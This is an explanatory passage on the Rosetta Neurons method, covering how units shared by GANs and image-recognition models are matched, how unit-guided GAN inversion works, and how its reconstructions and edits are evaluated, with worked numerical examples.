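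The published version of *Rosetta Neurons* gives the exact locations of four concepts shared by StyleGAN2 and the recognition models. The paper identifies the first as the colour red.

| Concept | StyleGAN2 layer | Layers in the three ResNet50s | Layers in the two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | 9 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 9, 10 |

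The unit for red is in a later layer of StyleGAN2 than the other three, but in the earliest layers of the transformers. This reversal makes sense because pixels are a generator's output and a recognition model's input. Similarly, *GAN Dissection* found units for colours and edges mostly in a generator's later layers. Four selected examples can't establish a general pattern, but they show why the search has to compare units from all layers.

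### Why two GANs cannot be matched directly

Two recognition models can process the same photograph, so a researcher can correlate their units directly. GANs instead take codes as input, and two separately trained GANs would generally turn the same code into unrelated pictures, even if their codes had the same length. Positions in one picture would then not correspond to positions in the other, so correlating the GANs' units would be meaningless.

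A researcher could try to find codes that make two GANs produce the same picture. *Rosetta Neurons* notes that this is not straightforward, and it may be impossible for some pairs. For example, a generator of cats and a generator of horses may have no picture in common.

The researchers therefore match GANs only with recognition models. Two GANs can still be linked indirectly, since BigGAN and StyleGAN2 both have matches with DINO's ResNet50 and a unit in each GAN might match the same DINO unit. But the two GAN units could differ, because units that each correlate with a third don't always correlate with each other. The two matches also come from different sets of pictures. A DINO unit might match a unit for dogs' ears on BigGAN's pictures and a unit for cats' ears on StyleGAN2's, but those matches wouldn't show whether either GAN unit would respond to the other animal.

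### The tongue that isn't there

In one picture from the briard dictionary, the "tongue" units of StyleGAN-XL and DINO's ResNet50 are active even though the dog's tongue isn't visible. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests this may be a spurious correlation, caused by the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

A simple calculation shows how easily this could happen. In a hypothetical set of dog pictures, each divided into a 16 × 16 grid, 80% of the dogs have a visible tongue. One unit is active only at the position of a visible tongue. Another is active at the position just below the nose in every picture. If visible tongues always appear at that position, the two units have a correlation of about 0.89. They respond to different things but would probably pass the mutual test unless better matches were available.

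To separate the two units, a researcher would need more pictures of dogs with closed mouths, or of tongues in unusual places, because more pictures like those already in the search would not lower this correlation. The GAN makes all the images in the search, so it determines how often dogs with closed mouths or tongues in unusual places appear.

Adding recognition models may not help either. If tongues and muzzles appear together in nearly all the training photographs, several networks could learn to respond to the same surroundings. Their units would therefore match, but it would still be unclear whether they detect the tongue or the muzzle around it.

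In this example, StyleGAN-XL's unit was active, but the generator drew no tongue. The unit therefore doesn't always produce the object a person would name it after, just as the door units in *GAN Dissection* produced no door in the sky.

### Shared concepts that the search misses

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that this is common. As a result, two networks can represent the same concept even when no unit in one closely matches a unit in the other.

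*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates how much the correlation between two units falls when units mix features. Suppose a recognition unit responds only to noses, while a GAN unit responds equally to noses, wheels and brickwork. If the three features vary independently and equally strongly, the units have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the GAN unit mixes n features, the correlation is 1/√n. If each unit mixes two features and they share only one, the correlation is 0.5.

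A correlation of 0.58 doesn't rule out a match, because the mutual test uses only the rank of each correlation. But a mixed unit can more easily be outranked by a unit that happens to be active in similar pictures.

Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. They learned many of the same features but spread them differently across their units. When the researchers compared how the units combined the shared features, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. Matching these features instead of the units gave much higher scores for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but a lower score for those with 8. The researchers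 suspect that the smallest networks had too few features in common.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* extends this approach by fitting sparse autoencoders to several vision models jointly, so that the models share one set of features from the start. This can capture concepts spread over many units. The search in *Rosetta Neurons* has the advantage of using existing units and requiring no further training. However, its dictionary of about 50 concepts lists only what single units share, and the networks may have much more in common.

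### How many matches would occur by chance?

The mutual test always finds at least one match, even between networks with random weights, because the two units with the highest correlation in the whole table are each other's best match. To judge how many matches are meaningful, a researcher needs to know how many the same search would find between networks that have learned nothing in common.

*Rosetta Neurons* reports no such baseline. Requiring a match in all five recognition models makes accidental matches less likely, because the same GAN unit would have to pass by chance five times. But the five tests are not independent, since three of the models are ResNet50s and four were trained on ImageNet. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues added controls with untrained networks and shuffled inputs and found few matches in either case, although they used diffusion models instead of GANs.

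The 2026 study also examined how the number of images affects the matches. For one diffusion model and a version of CLIP, the set of matches became stable by 50,000 images, about 30 times the 1,600 used in the 2023 search. This result may not apply directly to a GAN with K = 5, but it is unclear how much the 2023 dictionaries would change with a new sample of latent codes.

The recognition models learned mainly from photographs, but the search uses only generated pictures, which could affect the matches it finds. Dravid and colleagues tested this by matching two recognition models twice, once on photographs and once on images from a diffusion model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many matches as the photographs. The overlap, which is the number of matches found in both sets divided by the number of distinct matches found in either, was roughly 0.8. These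 figures imply that about 86 of every 100 matches found on photographs also appeared on generated images. The agreement could be lower with BigGAN's pictures, because the diffusion model is a newer generator.

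## How does GAN inversion turn a unit's activity into a picture?

The matching search might pair a unit in StyleGAN2 with one in DINO, but a person still has to work out what the two respond to. Heatmaps over existing pictures help but can leave several interpretations open. *Rosetta Neurons* therefore also describes a way to make new pictures, by searching for latent codes that reproduce a given activation map. This search is a variant of GAN inversion, which researchers first developed to find latent codes for photographs.

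### Finding the code for a photograph

A GAN can make a generated face look older if someone moves its latent code in the right direction. To do the same to a real photograph, they first need a code that reproduces it. GAN inversion takes a target image x and a trained generator G, and looks for that code:

z* = the z that minimises ℓ(G(z), x)

Here ℓ measures the difference between two images. It can be the average difference between their pixels or a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares the features that a recognition network computes for small patches. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts inversion methods into optimisation, trained encoders, and hybrids of the two.

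Optimisation usually means gradient descent on the code, with the generator's weights fixed. Suppose a tiny generator has one code number z and makes one pixel of brightness 2z, and the target brightness is 6. At z = 1 the pixel has brightness 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so increasing z reduces the error. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, z rises to 2.6 and the brightness to 5.2, which cuts the error to 0.64. A second step cuts it to about 0.03. A real generator has hundreds of code numbers and many layers, but the computer can still work backwards through the layers to find a slope for each number.

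This is difficult because the error of a real generator has many dips and flat stretches. For example, the target might show a white ball of 100 pixels on the right of a black background, while the current code puts the ball on the left. The two images differ in 200 pixels. If a small change to the code moves the ball slightly to the right, they still differ in 200 pixels, so the slope doesn't indicate that the change helped. Perceptual distances reduce this problem but don't remove it.

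The result therefore depends heavily on the starting code. A researcher can try several random starts and keep the best result, or start from the average w of a StyleGAN. They can also use a search method that doesn't use gradients, such as CMA, which tries a batch of codes and then concentrates the next batch around the best ones. In a comparison that Xia and colleagues cite, CMA and a variant of it worked best for difficult image sets such as cars in StyleGAN2.

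An encoder is a second network, E, that outputs a code directly instead of searching for one. It is trained on many images to minimise the difference between each image x and its reconstruction G(E(x)). It needs only one pass per image, but it reproduces the image less faithfully than a search does, and reconstructed faces sometimes lose the person's identity. Hybrid methods start optimisation from the encoder's code, which saves some of the time. In 2021, Xia and colleagues concluded that no method yet offered both speed and high accuracy.

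Some hybrids also adjust the generator's weights until it can reproduce the photograph. This is useful for photo editing but makes units harder to study, because a unit may no longer respond to the same thing after its weights change.

### Searching in z, w or W+

For a StyleGAN, the researcher must also choose whether to search for z or w. Inversion usually works better with w, which is less entangled, but a single w still can't reproduce most photographs exactly.

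A StyleGAN normally sends the same w to every layer, while a code in W+ holds a separate w for each. StyleGAN2 has 14 such layers at 256 × 256 pixels, so a code in W+ has 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers instead of 512. This extra freedom lets one layer use a w that suits the target's outline while another uses a w that suits its colours, even if no single w would give both.

In *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, Wulff and Torralba (2020) measured the gain on 20 photographs from each of four categories. The numbers below are LPIPS distances between the photographs and their reconstructions, so lower is better. The last column shows the results with an added penalty for unusual codes.

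| Photographs | W | W+ | W+ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Cars | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Horses | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Churches | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

W+ roughly halved the error in every category. But it allows so much freedom that a StyleGAN trained only on faces can produce a picture of a car. The codes for such pictures lie in parts of W+ where the generator works poorly. Halfway between the codes for the car and a face, it mostly produces noise.

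The penalty in the last column is meant to keep the search out of those parts. To design it, Wulff and Torralba needed to know which values of w are usual, but their distribution was irregular and hard to describe. They found that most of the irregularity came from the last step of the mapping network, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. Multiplying the negative numbers by 5 undoes that step, and the result is close to a multivariate normal distribution. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the centre of that distribution, scaled by how much the codes normally vary in each direction.

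They then tested whether inversion finds the right code, using generated pictures whose codes they already knew. For church pictures made from W+ codes, the image error was slightly lower without the penalty (0.07 instead of 0.09), but the recovered code was about four times as far from the true one (a distance of 415 instead of 102). A close reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the code, or the internal activity, that would normally produce the picture.

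The difference became visible in pictures generated halfway between two reconstructed photographs. In total, 22 people made 1,388 comparisons and judged the halfway picture from the inversions with the penalty more realistic in 70.2% of them. The share was 89.9% for faces but only 57.1% for churches.

The extra freedom of W+ has a drawback for studying units. If the layers receive w vectors that don't fit together, the units can take combinations of values that are rare or absent in ordinary generated pictures. Directly editing a unit carries the same risk, which was one reason to search for a code instead.

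### Why BigGAN is harder to invert

BigGAN has no w, so the search has to use z. Xia and colleagues note that drawing z from a normal distribution limits what the codes can express and how well they separate properties of the picture. BigGAN's training also lacked the smoothing term used for StyleGAN2, so a small step in z may barely change the picture at one point and transform it at another.

BigGAN also needs a class label. If the label is "goldfish", no z is likely to reproduce a photograph of a church. The researcher must know the class in advance, try many classes, or search for a class vector along with z. A StyleGAN2 trained on cats has only one category, so any starting code gives roughly the right kind of picture.

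ImageNet's variety also makes inversion harder. BigGAN has low recall, so many photographs have no close match among the pictures it can make, however good the search is. Any generator that covers a thousand classes has this problem, including StyleGAN-XL, although StyleGAN-XL has higher recall and an intermediate latent vector w.

These reasons come from the design of the generators, not from a direct comparison on the same photographs. Research on inversion has nevertheless concentrated on StyleGANs. Of the 29 methods in the survey's table, 23 cover a StyleGAN and only one covers BigGAN. Demand for face editing probably explains part of that imbalance.

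### Matching units instead of pixels

Ordinary inversion compares the generated picture with a photograph. Unit-guided inversion compares activation maps instead. Given a photograph I, a generator G and a recognition model D such as DINO, it works as follows:

1. Pass the photograph through D and record the activation maps of its shared units. These are the targets.
2. Choose a random z and run G, recording the maps of the paired units in G.
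3. Compute how well each map in G agrees with its target.
4. Work backwards from the result to z, and change z to improve the agreement.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new z, leaving the weights of both networks fixed.

*Rosetta Neurons* gives the quantity to minimise as:

loss(z) = −A(z) + α × R(z)

A(z) is the agreement, averaged over all matched pairs of a unit j in G and a unit k in D. For one pair it is:

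Σ (Gⱼ(x) − mean of Gⱼ)(Dₖ(x) − mean of Dₖ) ÷ √(var(Gⱼ) × var(Dₖ))

Gⱼ(x) is the value of the GAN's unit at position x in the generated picture, Dₖ(x) is the value of the recognition unit at the same position in the photograph, and Σ sums over all positions. The means and variances come from the earlier matching search and are calculated over all the images used there.

R(z) is a regulariser, a term that discourages large codes. It is either the L1 norm, based on the absolute values in z, or the L2 norm, based on their squares. The coefficient α sets its strength. Without the regulariser, the search could improve the agreement by moving z to extreme values that the generator rarely or never received in training.

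If α were large, the regulariser would pull every search towards zero, where very few of BigGAN's codes lie, and pictures from different starts would become more alike. Most of the 140-number codes have a length close to √140, or about 11.8, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. Xia and colleagues describe this as a "soap bubble".

The researchers used the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the code. They ran it for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 for StyleGAN2 and 0.01 for BigGAN. The rate rose from zero over the first 25 steps and fell back to zero over the last 125. One picture took less than five minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor, an A100.

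No step compares pixels, so the generator doesn't have to be able to reproduce the photograph. A photograph of a dog can supply targets for a cat generator, as long as the two networks share units for features such as noses, ears and outlines. The same formula can also be used with targets edited by hand, or added to an ordinary reconstruction loss. When adding it to the reconstruction loss for StyleGAN-XL, the researchers set α to 0.1 and gave the agreement a weight of 1.

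The method requires no new training. By contrast, Wehrheim, Osuna and Kaschube trained a network to convert a classifier's activity into a StyleGAN-XL code.

The recognition model runs only once, on the original photograph. The search then adjusts the GAN's units, on the assumption that the recognition units matched to them earlier would respond in the same way. A researcher can check this by passing the finished picture through the recognition model and comparing the new activation map with the target, but *Rosetta Neurons* describes no such check.

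### Agreement has no upper limit

The formula for agreement resembles a correlation, but its values can fall outside the range −1 to 1. An ordinary correlation between two maps divides by the variation within those maps, so doubling every value in one map doesn't change the correlation. The formula in *Rosetta Neurons* divides by the variation over the whole matching set, which stays fixed during the search. Stronger activity can therefore increase the agreement without making the pattern more accurate.

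Suppose each unit has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 over the matching set. On a grid of four positions, the target map is (0, 0, 0, 4). Its deviations from the mean are (−1, −1, −1, 3). If the GAN's unit has exactly the same map, the products of the deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 9. They add up to 12, and dividing by √(4 × 4) = 4 gives an agreement of 3. Other maps give these results:

| Map of the GAN's unit | Agreement in the published formula | Ordinary correlation with the target |
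|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 4), identical to the target | 3 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8), twice as strong | 6 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 8, 8), stronger and half in the wrong place | 4 | 0.58 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), entirely in the wrong place | −1 | −0.33 |

The map with twice the activity has twice the agreement of the exact copy. Even the map that is half in the wrong place has higher agreement than the exact copy, because its strong activity at the right position outweighs the error.

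At the fourth position, every increase of 1 in the GAN's unit adds 0.75 to the agreement, whether the unit is at 2 or at 20, so nothing in the formula makes the search stop at the target's value of 4. In practice, the regulariser, the 500-step limit, and the range of values that the generator can produce from any code limit the activity.

When the loss includes many pairs, the lack of a limit also affects how much each pair counts. A target ten standard deviations above its mean has ten times the influence of a target one standard deviation above. The published formula also sums over positions without dividing by their number, so a pair compared on a 32 × 32 grid has four times as many terms as one on a 16 × 16 grid. A few strong units on fine grids could therefore determine most of the picture. A program that normalised the maps differently from the published formula might not weight the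 pairs this way.

An older method suggests that stronger activity doesn't always make the picture clearer. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes activation maximisation with a generator. The method searches for a code whose picture activates a chosen neuron in a classifier as strongly as possible, running the picture through the classifier at every step. The researchers found no correlation between how active a neuron was and how recognisable its picture was. They also had to limit each number in the code to a normal range, between zero and three standard deviations, which substantially improved the pictures.

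The published form of unit-guided inversion falls between ordinary inversion and activation maximisation. The target map determines where the GAN's unit should be more or less active than usual, but the search can push that activity well beyond the level in the photograph.

### How features move, appear and disappear

Taking means over the whole matching set lets the search use the absence of a feature as a target, which an ordinary correlation within one image can't do.

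Suppose the units above respond to tongues and the photograph shows a dog with its mouth closed, so the target map is (0, 0, 0, 0). An ordinary correlation with this map is undefined because the map has no variation. The published formula instead uses deviations from the usual mean of 1, which are (−1, −1, −1, −1). If the current picture has a tongue at the fourth position, with the map (0, 0, 0, 4), the agreement is 0. Removing the tongue changes the map to (0, 0, 0, 0) and raises the agreement to 1, which pushes the search toward removing it.

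*Rosetta Neurons* describes two typical behaviours:

- **Alignment.** Both the starting picture and the photograph contain the feature, but in different places. The search moves it to the place in the photograph. For example, moving the activity from the first position to the fourth raises the agreement from −1 to 3 in the table above. With units for noses, ears and outlines in the loss together, the animal takes on the pose in the photograph.
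- **Appearance or disappearance.** Only one of the two contains the feature. If it is the photograph, the search adds the feature to the picture. If it is the starting picture, the search removes it.

In both cases, the search has to find a code that gives the wanted activity, and the generator may not have one. Following the gradient may also lead to a local minimum, where any small change to the code makes the match worse. Searching by units changes what the code has to match, but poor starting points are still a problem.

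A different normalisation could discourage exaggerated activity while still letting the search make features appear and disappear. It would still measure the two maps' deviations from the general means, but would divide by the size of those deviations in the current pair of images instead of the variation over the whole matching set. In the examples above, the exact copy would score 1, the map with twice the activity 0.96, and the map half in the wrong place 0.46. Removing the tongue would still raise the score from 0 to 1.

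### Rendering a single unit

When the loss includes all the shared units, the picture resembles the photograph in many ways at once, so it doesn't show what each unit contributes. To picture one unit, the researchers keep only its pair in the loss. They take one target map, run the search from several random codes, and compare the results.

Ordinary inversion can use different starts to find the single best reconstruction. Here, the differences between the results help identify what the unit responds to. All the pictures must produce similar activity in the chosen unit, but they don't have to match the photograph in any other way. Features that vary between pictures are therefore unlikely to be what the unit responds to, while features that all the pictures share are candidates.

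*Rosetta Neurons* gives an example of a unit that could be responding to hats or to the colour red. A heatmap over a red hat can't show which, because the hat and the red area are in the same place. The paper shows two new pictures optimised for this unit and concludes from them that it responds to red, not to hats.

If red keeps appearing where the target map is active, that is evidence for "red". The absence of hats is weaker evidence against "hat", because the pictures come from a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of cats, and it may rarely produce a hat from any code. A hat unit in the recognition model could then have a matching GAN unit that responds to the colours or shapes hats often have, and the pictures would show those instead.

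Two pictures are also very few. Suppose a viewer could notice any of 50 features, each of which appears in 20% of the generator's pictures regardless of the unit. If the features occur independently, each has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of appearing in both pictures, so on average two of the 50 would appear in both by accident. With five pictures, the chance for each feature falls to about 0.03%, and the chance that any of the 50 appears in all five by accident is under 2%.

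More pictures don't help with features that nearly all the generator's pictures have. Every result from a cat generator will probably contain a cat, whichever unit is in the loss. A researcher can identify such features by generating a second set of pictures from random codes, with no search. If cats are equally common in both sets but red areas are much more common in the searched set, the cats come from the generator's training and the red comes from the search.

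Because agreement has no limit, the loss rewards ever stronger activity. With only one pair in the loss, no other unit counteracts this, so the red may be brighter or cover more of the picture than in the photograph. The pictures can suggest which colour the unit responds to, but they are a poor guide to how much of it the unit needs.

Once the pictures suggest that a unit responds to red, a researcher can test the idea by giving the recognition model photographs of blue hats, red hats and red objects that aren't hats. A unit for red should respond to the red hats and the other red objects, but not to the blue hats. A unit for hats should respond to hats of both colours. A unit that responds only to red hats would fit neither label.

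## Do the reconstructions and edits show that shared units carry the concept?

If two matched units carry the concept "nose", their activation maps should help a search reproduce a photograph of a nose, and editing the GAN unit's map should change the nose in the picture. *Rosetta Neurons* tries both, but it measures only reconstruction, on 5,000 photographs, and shows the edits through selected examples. The results make a good case that the maps of shared units can steer a GAN, but they don't establish that the units themselves produce the objects.

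### Three ways to score a reconstruction

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² ÷ MSE)

M is the largest value a pixel can have, and a higher PSNR is better. If black is 0 and white is 1, an MSE of 0.04 means that pixels are typically wrong by 0.2, and the PSNR is about 14.

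Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For one pair of windows it is:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s + c₂) ÷ [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightnesses of the windows, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, s is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If two windows have the same average and variance, their SSIM is roughly the correlation between their pixels.

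LPIPS, the perceptual distance mentioned earlier, was designed to agree better with human judgement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected people's judgements of how similar images looked. Distances between a network's features fitted those judgements much better than PSNR or SSIM did. The survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

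LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w × (f₁ − f₂)‖²

The vectors f₁ and f₂ hold the network's features at one position in each image, and w weights each channel. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.

### Reconstructing 5,000 photographs

The researchers took five photographs from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training images. They then searched for StyleGAN-XL codes that would reproduce the photographs. The baseline search used only a perceptual loss. Three other searches added guidance from units that StyleGAN-XL shares with DINO's ResNet50, with CLIP's ResNet50, or with all five recognition models.

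The search settings came from Sauer and colleagues. In their version, a pretrained classifier first predicts the photograph's class. The search then starts from an average w for the likely classes and runs for 1,000 steps.

| Loss used in the search | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss alone | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
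| With CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With all matches | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

All three guided searches beat the baseline on every score. The largest gain in PSNR was 1.43 decibels, which means the squared error fell by about 28%. Sauer and colleagues reported a PSNR of 10.85 for BigGAN and 13.45 for StyleGAN-XL when they inverted photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. The largest gain from guidance is therefore a bit more than half the 2.60-decibel difference between those two models, although the resolutions differ.

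The reconstructions are still rough. A PSNR of 15.42 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 17% of the full range, down from 20%. The LPIPS scores are also high. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019), a study of image enhancement, pictures that people rated highly usually scored between 0 and 0.15.

Using all the matches gave the best PSNR and SSIM but the worst LPIPS of the three guided searches. Random variation between photographs is unlikely to explain this. If LPIPS had a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs, the standard error over 5,000 of them would be about 0.0014, far less than the gap between 0.44 and 0.46. The units common to all five models may mostly capture layout and colour, which strongly affect PSNR, and capture less of the texture that affects LPIPS. The paper neither explains the difference nor tests this idea.

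### Why guidance might help

*Rosetta Neurons* suggests that guidance acts directly on the generator's early layers and constrains the picture's layout. This would narrow the search and help it avoid poor local minima.

LPIPS fell in all three guided searches, which gives this explanation some support. If the baseline search had always found the code with the lowest perceptual loss, adding another term could not have lowered that loss. So if the perceptual loss in the search was close to LPIPS, the baseline must often have stopped at a poor code, and guidance must have led to better ones.

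But this doesn't show that the matched units were responsible. The published formula for the guided search adds two terms to the baseline, the regulariser and the agreement between the units. The table has no row for the regulariser alone, so some of the gain could come from the regulariser.

Guidance also gives the search more information about the photograph, namely DINO's or CLIP's activity. A researcher could supply the same information without matched units by passing each generated picture through DINO and comparing the resulting features with the photograph's. If that worked equally well, the gain from guidance would be evidence that DINO's features are useful, but not that the GAN has units for the same concepts.

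A better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a more meaningful code, as the tests of W+ showed. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for inversions with more free numbers. Guidance adds no free numbers, so it avoids that problem. A researcher could test whether guided codes are more meaningful by applying the same edits to guided and unguided reconstructions and comparing the results.

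### Turning sketches and dogs into cats

The guided search doesn't need a pixel loss, so the researchers could also use sketches and cartoons as targets for StyleGAN2s trained on cats and horses. The resulting pictures look like photographs but keep the drawing's pose and layout. A pixel loss would have pushed the generator towards black lines on white paper, which it never learned to make.

The same procedure turned photographs of dogs into pictures of cats in similar poses. This is good evidence that the maps carry information about position that applies to both animals, because random cats would rarely match the dog's pose and no pixel loss enforced the match. However, the search used many units together, so an outline unit might account for most of the pose and the nose unit for little of it.

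### Zooming, shifting and copying

For edits, the researchers started from a generated picture instead of a photograph. They recorded the maps of the GAN's own shared units, altered those maps, and searched for a new code that produced the altered versions. They did this with both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, and made three changes to the layout:

- **Zoom.** They doubled the width and height of every map, then cropped the centre back to the original size. The search started from the original code.
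- **Shift.** They moved every map sideways and filled the gap with zeros. A 4 × 4 map moved by one position and an 8 × 8 map by two, so both moved by a quarter of the picture's width.
- **Copy and paste.** They made one copy of each map shifted left and another shifted right, then joined the left half of the first to the right half of the second. Starting from a random code worked better than starting from the original.

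One row of a map can show how copying works. The row (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) has an object in the middle. Shifting it left by two gives (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and shifting it right by two gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0). Joining the left half of the first result to the right half of the second gives (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0), a target with two objects.

These edits change all the shared units in the same way. They show that the units together describe the layout well enough to control it, even in BigGAN, but they can't show what any one unit does.

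### Removing beer and adding a tongue

The most specific edits changed only one or two units. The researchers looked through the shared units by hand for ones that corresponded to something in the picture. To remove that thing, they set every position in the unit's map to the map's lowest value, then searched for a matching code from the original starting point. These edits emptied the beer from a glass, reduced the stream of water in a fountain, cleared food from a plate, and removed a lava eruption and some trees.

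Raising a unit's values instead added crema (pale foam) to an espresso and a tongue to a dog. However, the "tongue" unit in the briard dictionary was also active in a picture with no visible tongue. The paper doesn't specify whether the edit used the same unit. If it did, the two results are compatible, because ordinary activity in the unit may not be enough to produce a tongue, while a search for higher activity may lead to codes that do.

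The paper also shows single-unit edits of real face photographs at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, using StyleGAN3. Sauer and colleagues found StyleGAN3 harder to edit than StyleGAN2, so these examples suggest that the method isn't limited to the generators that are easiest to edit. Before editing, the researchers reproduced each photograph with the method from *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021), which finds a code for the photograph, then keeps it fixed and adjusts the generator's weights until the output matches the photograph. This took 160 seconds, and the edit took 18.4 seconds.

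The edited generator therefore had different weights from the one used to find the matches. Its units may still have responded to the same things, since it was tuned to reproduce a single photograph, but the paper does not report repeating the matching after the tuning.

### Why the edits don't isolate a unit

The search changes many other units along with the "beer" unit, so any of them could be what removes the beer.

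In a hypothetical tiny generator, the code is a single number z, and two units, A and B, both always equal z. The amount of beer in the picture equals B, and no later layer uses A.

| Change | z | Unit A | Unit B | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Search for a code that makes A zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to zero directly | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The search removes the beer using unit A, even though A has no effect on the picture. A researcher can therefore control the beer by searching for a different value in A's map. But only a direct change to A, like the ablations of Bau and colleagues, shows that A doesn't produce the beer.

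Even so, a successful edit is stronger evidence than a heatmap. If the "beer" unit responded to the glass instead, the search could lower the unit's activation by removing the glass, and nothing in the search would favor leaving an empty glass behind. If many searches removed the beer and kept the glass, the unit would probably be tied more closely to beer than to glasses, at least among the pictures this GAN can make.

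After the search has emptied the glass, a researcher could go further and run the generator with the new code while copying the unit's original map back in. If the beer returned, the unit's activity would be enough to restore it under the new code. If the glass stayed empty, the other units would matter more. Like any direct edit, copying the map might cause artifacts.

The edits also use only the GAN's maps. To find out whether DINO's matched unit also responds to beer, a researcher would have to run DINO on the pictures from before and after the edit.

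### The missing comparisons

The reconstruction test has no control that uses unmatched units. The simplest control would pair each recognition unit with a random GAN unit. If the scores improved just as much, the matching would be irrelevant. But random pairs might mislead the search, and almost any sensible pairing would then look good by comparison. A stricter control would use pairs that correlate fairly highly but failed the mutual test. The equivalent control for the edits would be to lower randomly chosen units and count how often a recognisable object disappears.

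The paper also gives no count of failed edits. It names seven objects or features that the researchers removed, reduced or added by changing one or two units. Without knowing whether those seven successes came from eight attempts or 70, we can't judge how reliable the method is. The researchers also chose the units by hand, so we can't infer from these examples how an average shared unit would perform.

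No one judged the edits without knowing what was supposed to change. A blind test could show raters each pair of pictures in random order and ask them to describe the difference. If they wrote "the beer is gone" for the chosen unit but gave varied answers for random units, that would support the label. Their descriptions would also reveal unintended changes, such as a different table or background, that someone looking only at the glass might miss.

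In 2026, Dravid and colleagues compared shared units with randomly chosen unshared ones. They showed the AI model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. It answered yes more often for the shared units. To check its reliability, they asked it to predict which five of ten new images would activate a unit, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the view that shared units tend to respond to a single feature, though the judgments came from a model rather than from people.

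The same study compared a shared and an unshared unit on a practical task, but in a language model. Both units were active on JavaScript, and the researchers used each to pick out JavaScript functions from code in six programming languages. The shared unit's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for the unshared unit and 0.06 for random selection. A similar comparison for image edits would be very informative, but the study includes no guided inversions or image edits.

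## In what other ways can a GAN show what a classifier's unit encodes?

Unit-guided inversion needs a GAN unit that matches the classifier's unit, and *Rosetta Neurons* typically found only about 50 shared concepts per dataset. A ResNet50 has thousands of units, so the method can picture only a small share of them. Other methods don't need a match. A researcher can search for a generated image that strongly activates the unit, train a StyleGAN together with the classifier, or convert the classifier's activity directly into a StyleGAN-XL code.

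### Activation maximisation through a generator

The simplest form of activation maximisation changes an image's pixels directly. The results usually look unnatural because many small pixel changes can together make a unit very active.

Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a search could raise every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower the rest by 0.01. A person would barely see the difference, but the unit's activity would rise by 196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 20. Real units are more complicated, but similar patterns can excite them. Photographs almost never contain such patterns, so the patterns reveal little about what the unit normally detects.

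Early remedies were penalties written by hand, for example against sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for a generator's code instead:

y* = the y that maximises h(G(y)) − 0.005 × ‖y‖

Here h(G(y)) is the unit's activity when the classifier processes the generated picture, and ‖y‖ is the length of the code. The search can find only pictures that the generator can produce, which rules out most unnatural ones.

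The code represents activity in CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier, whereas BigGAN's code is random noise. The generator learned to rebuild photographs from this activity, with a discriminator pushing it towards realistic results. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced pictures full of repeated fragments, while codes from its fully connected layers produced whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search can't easily settle on a picture of one robin or of four.

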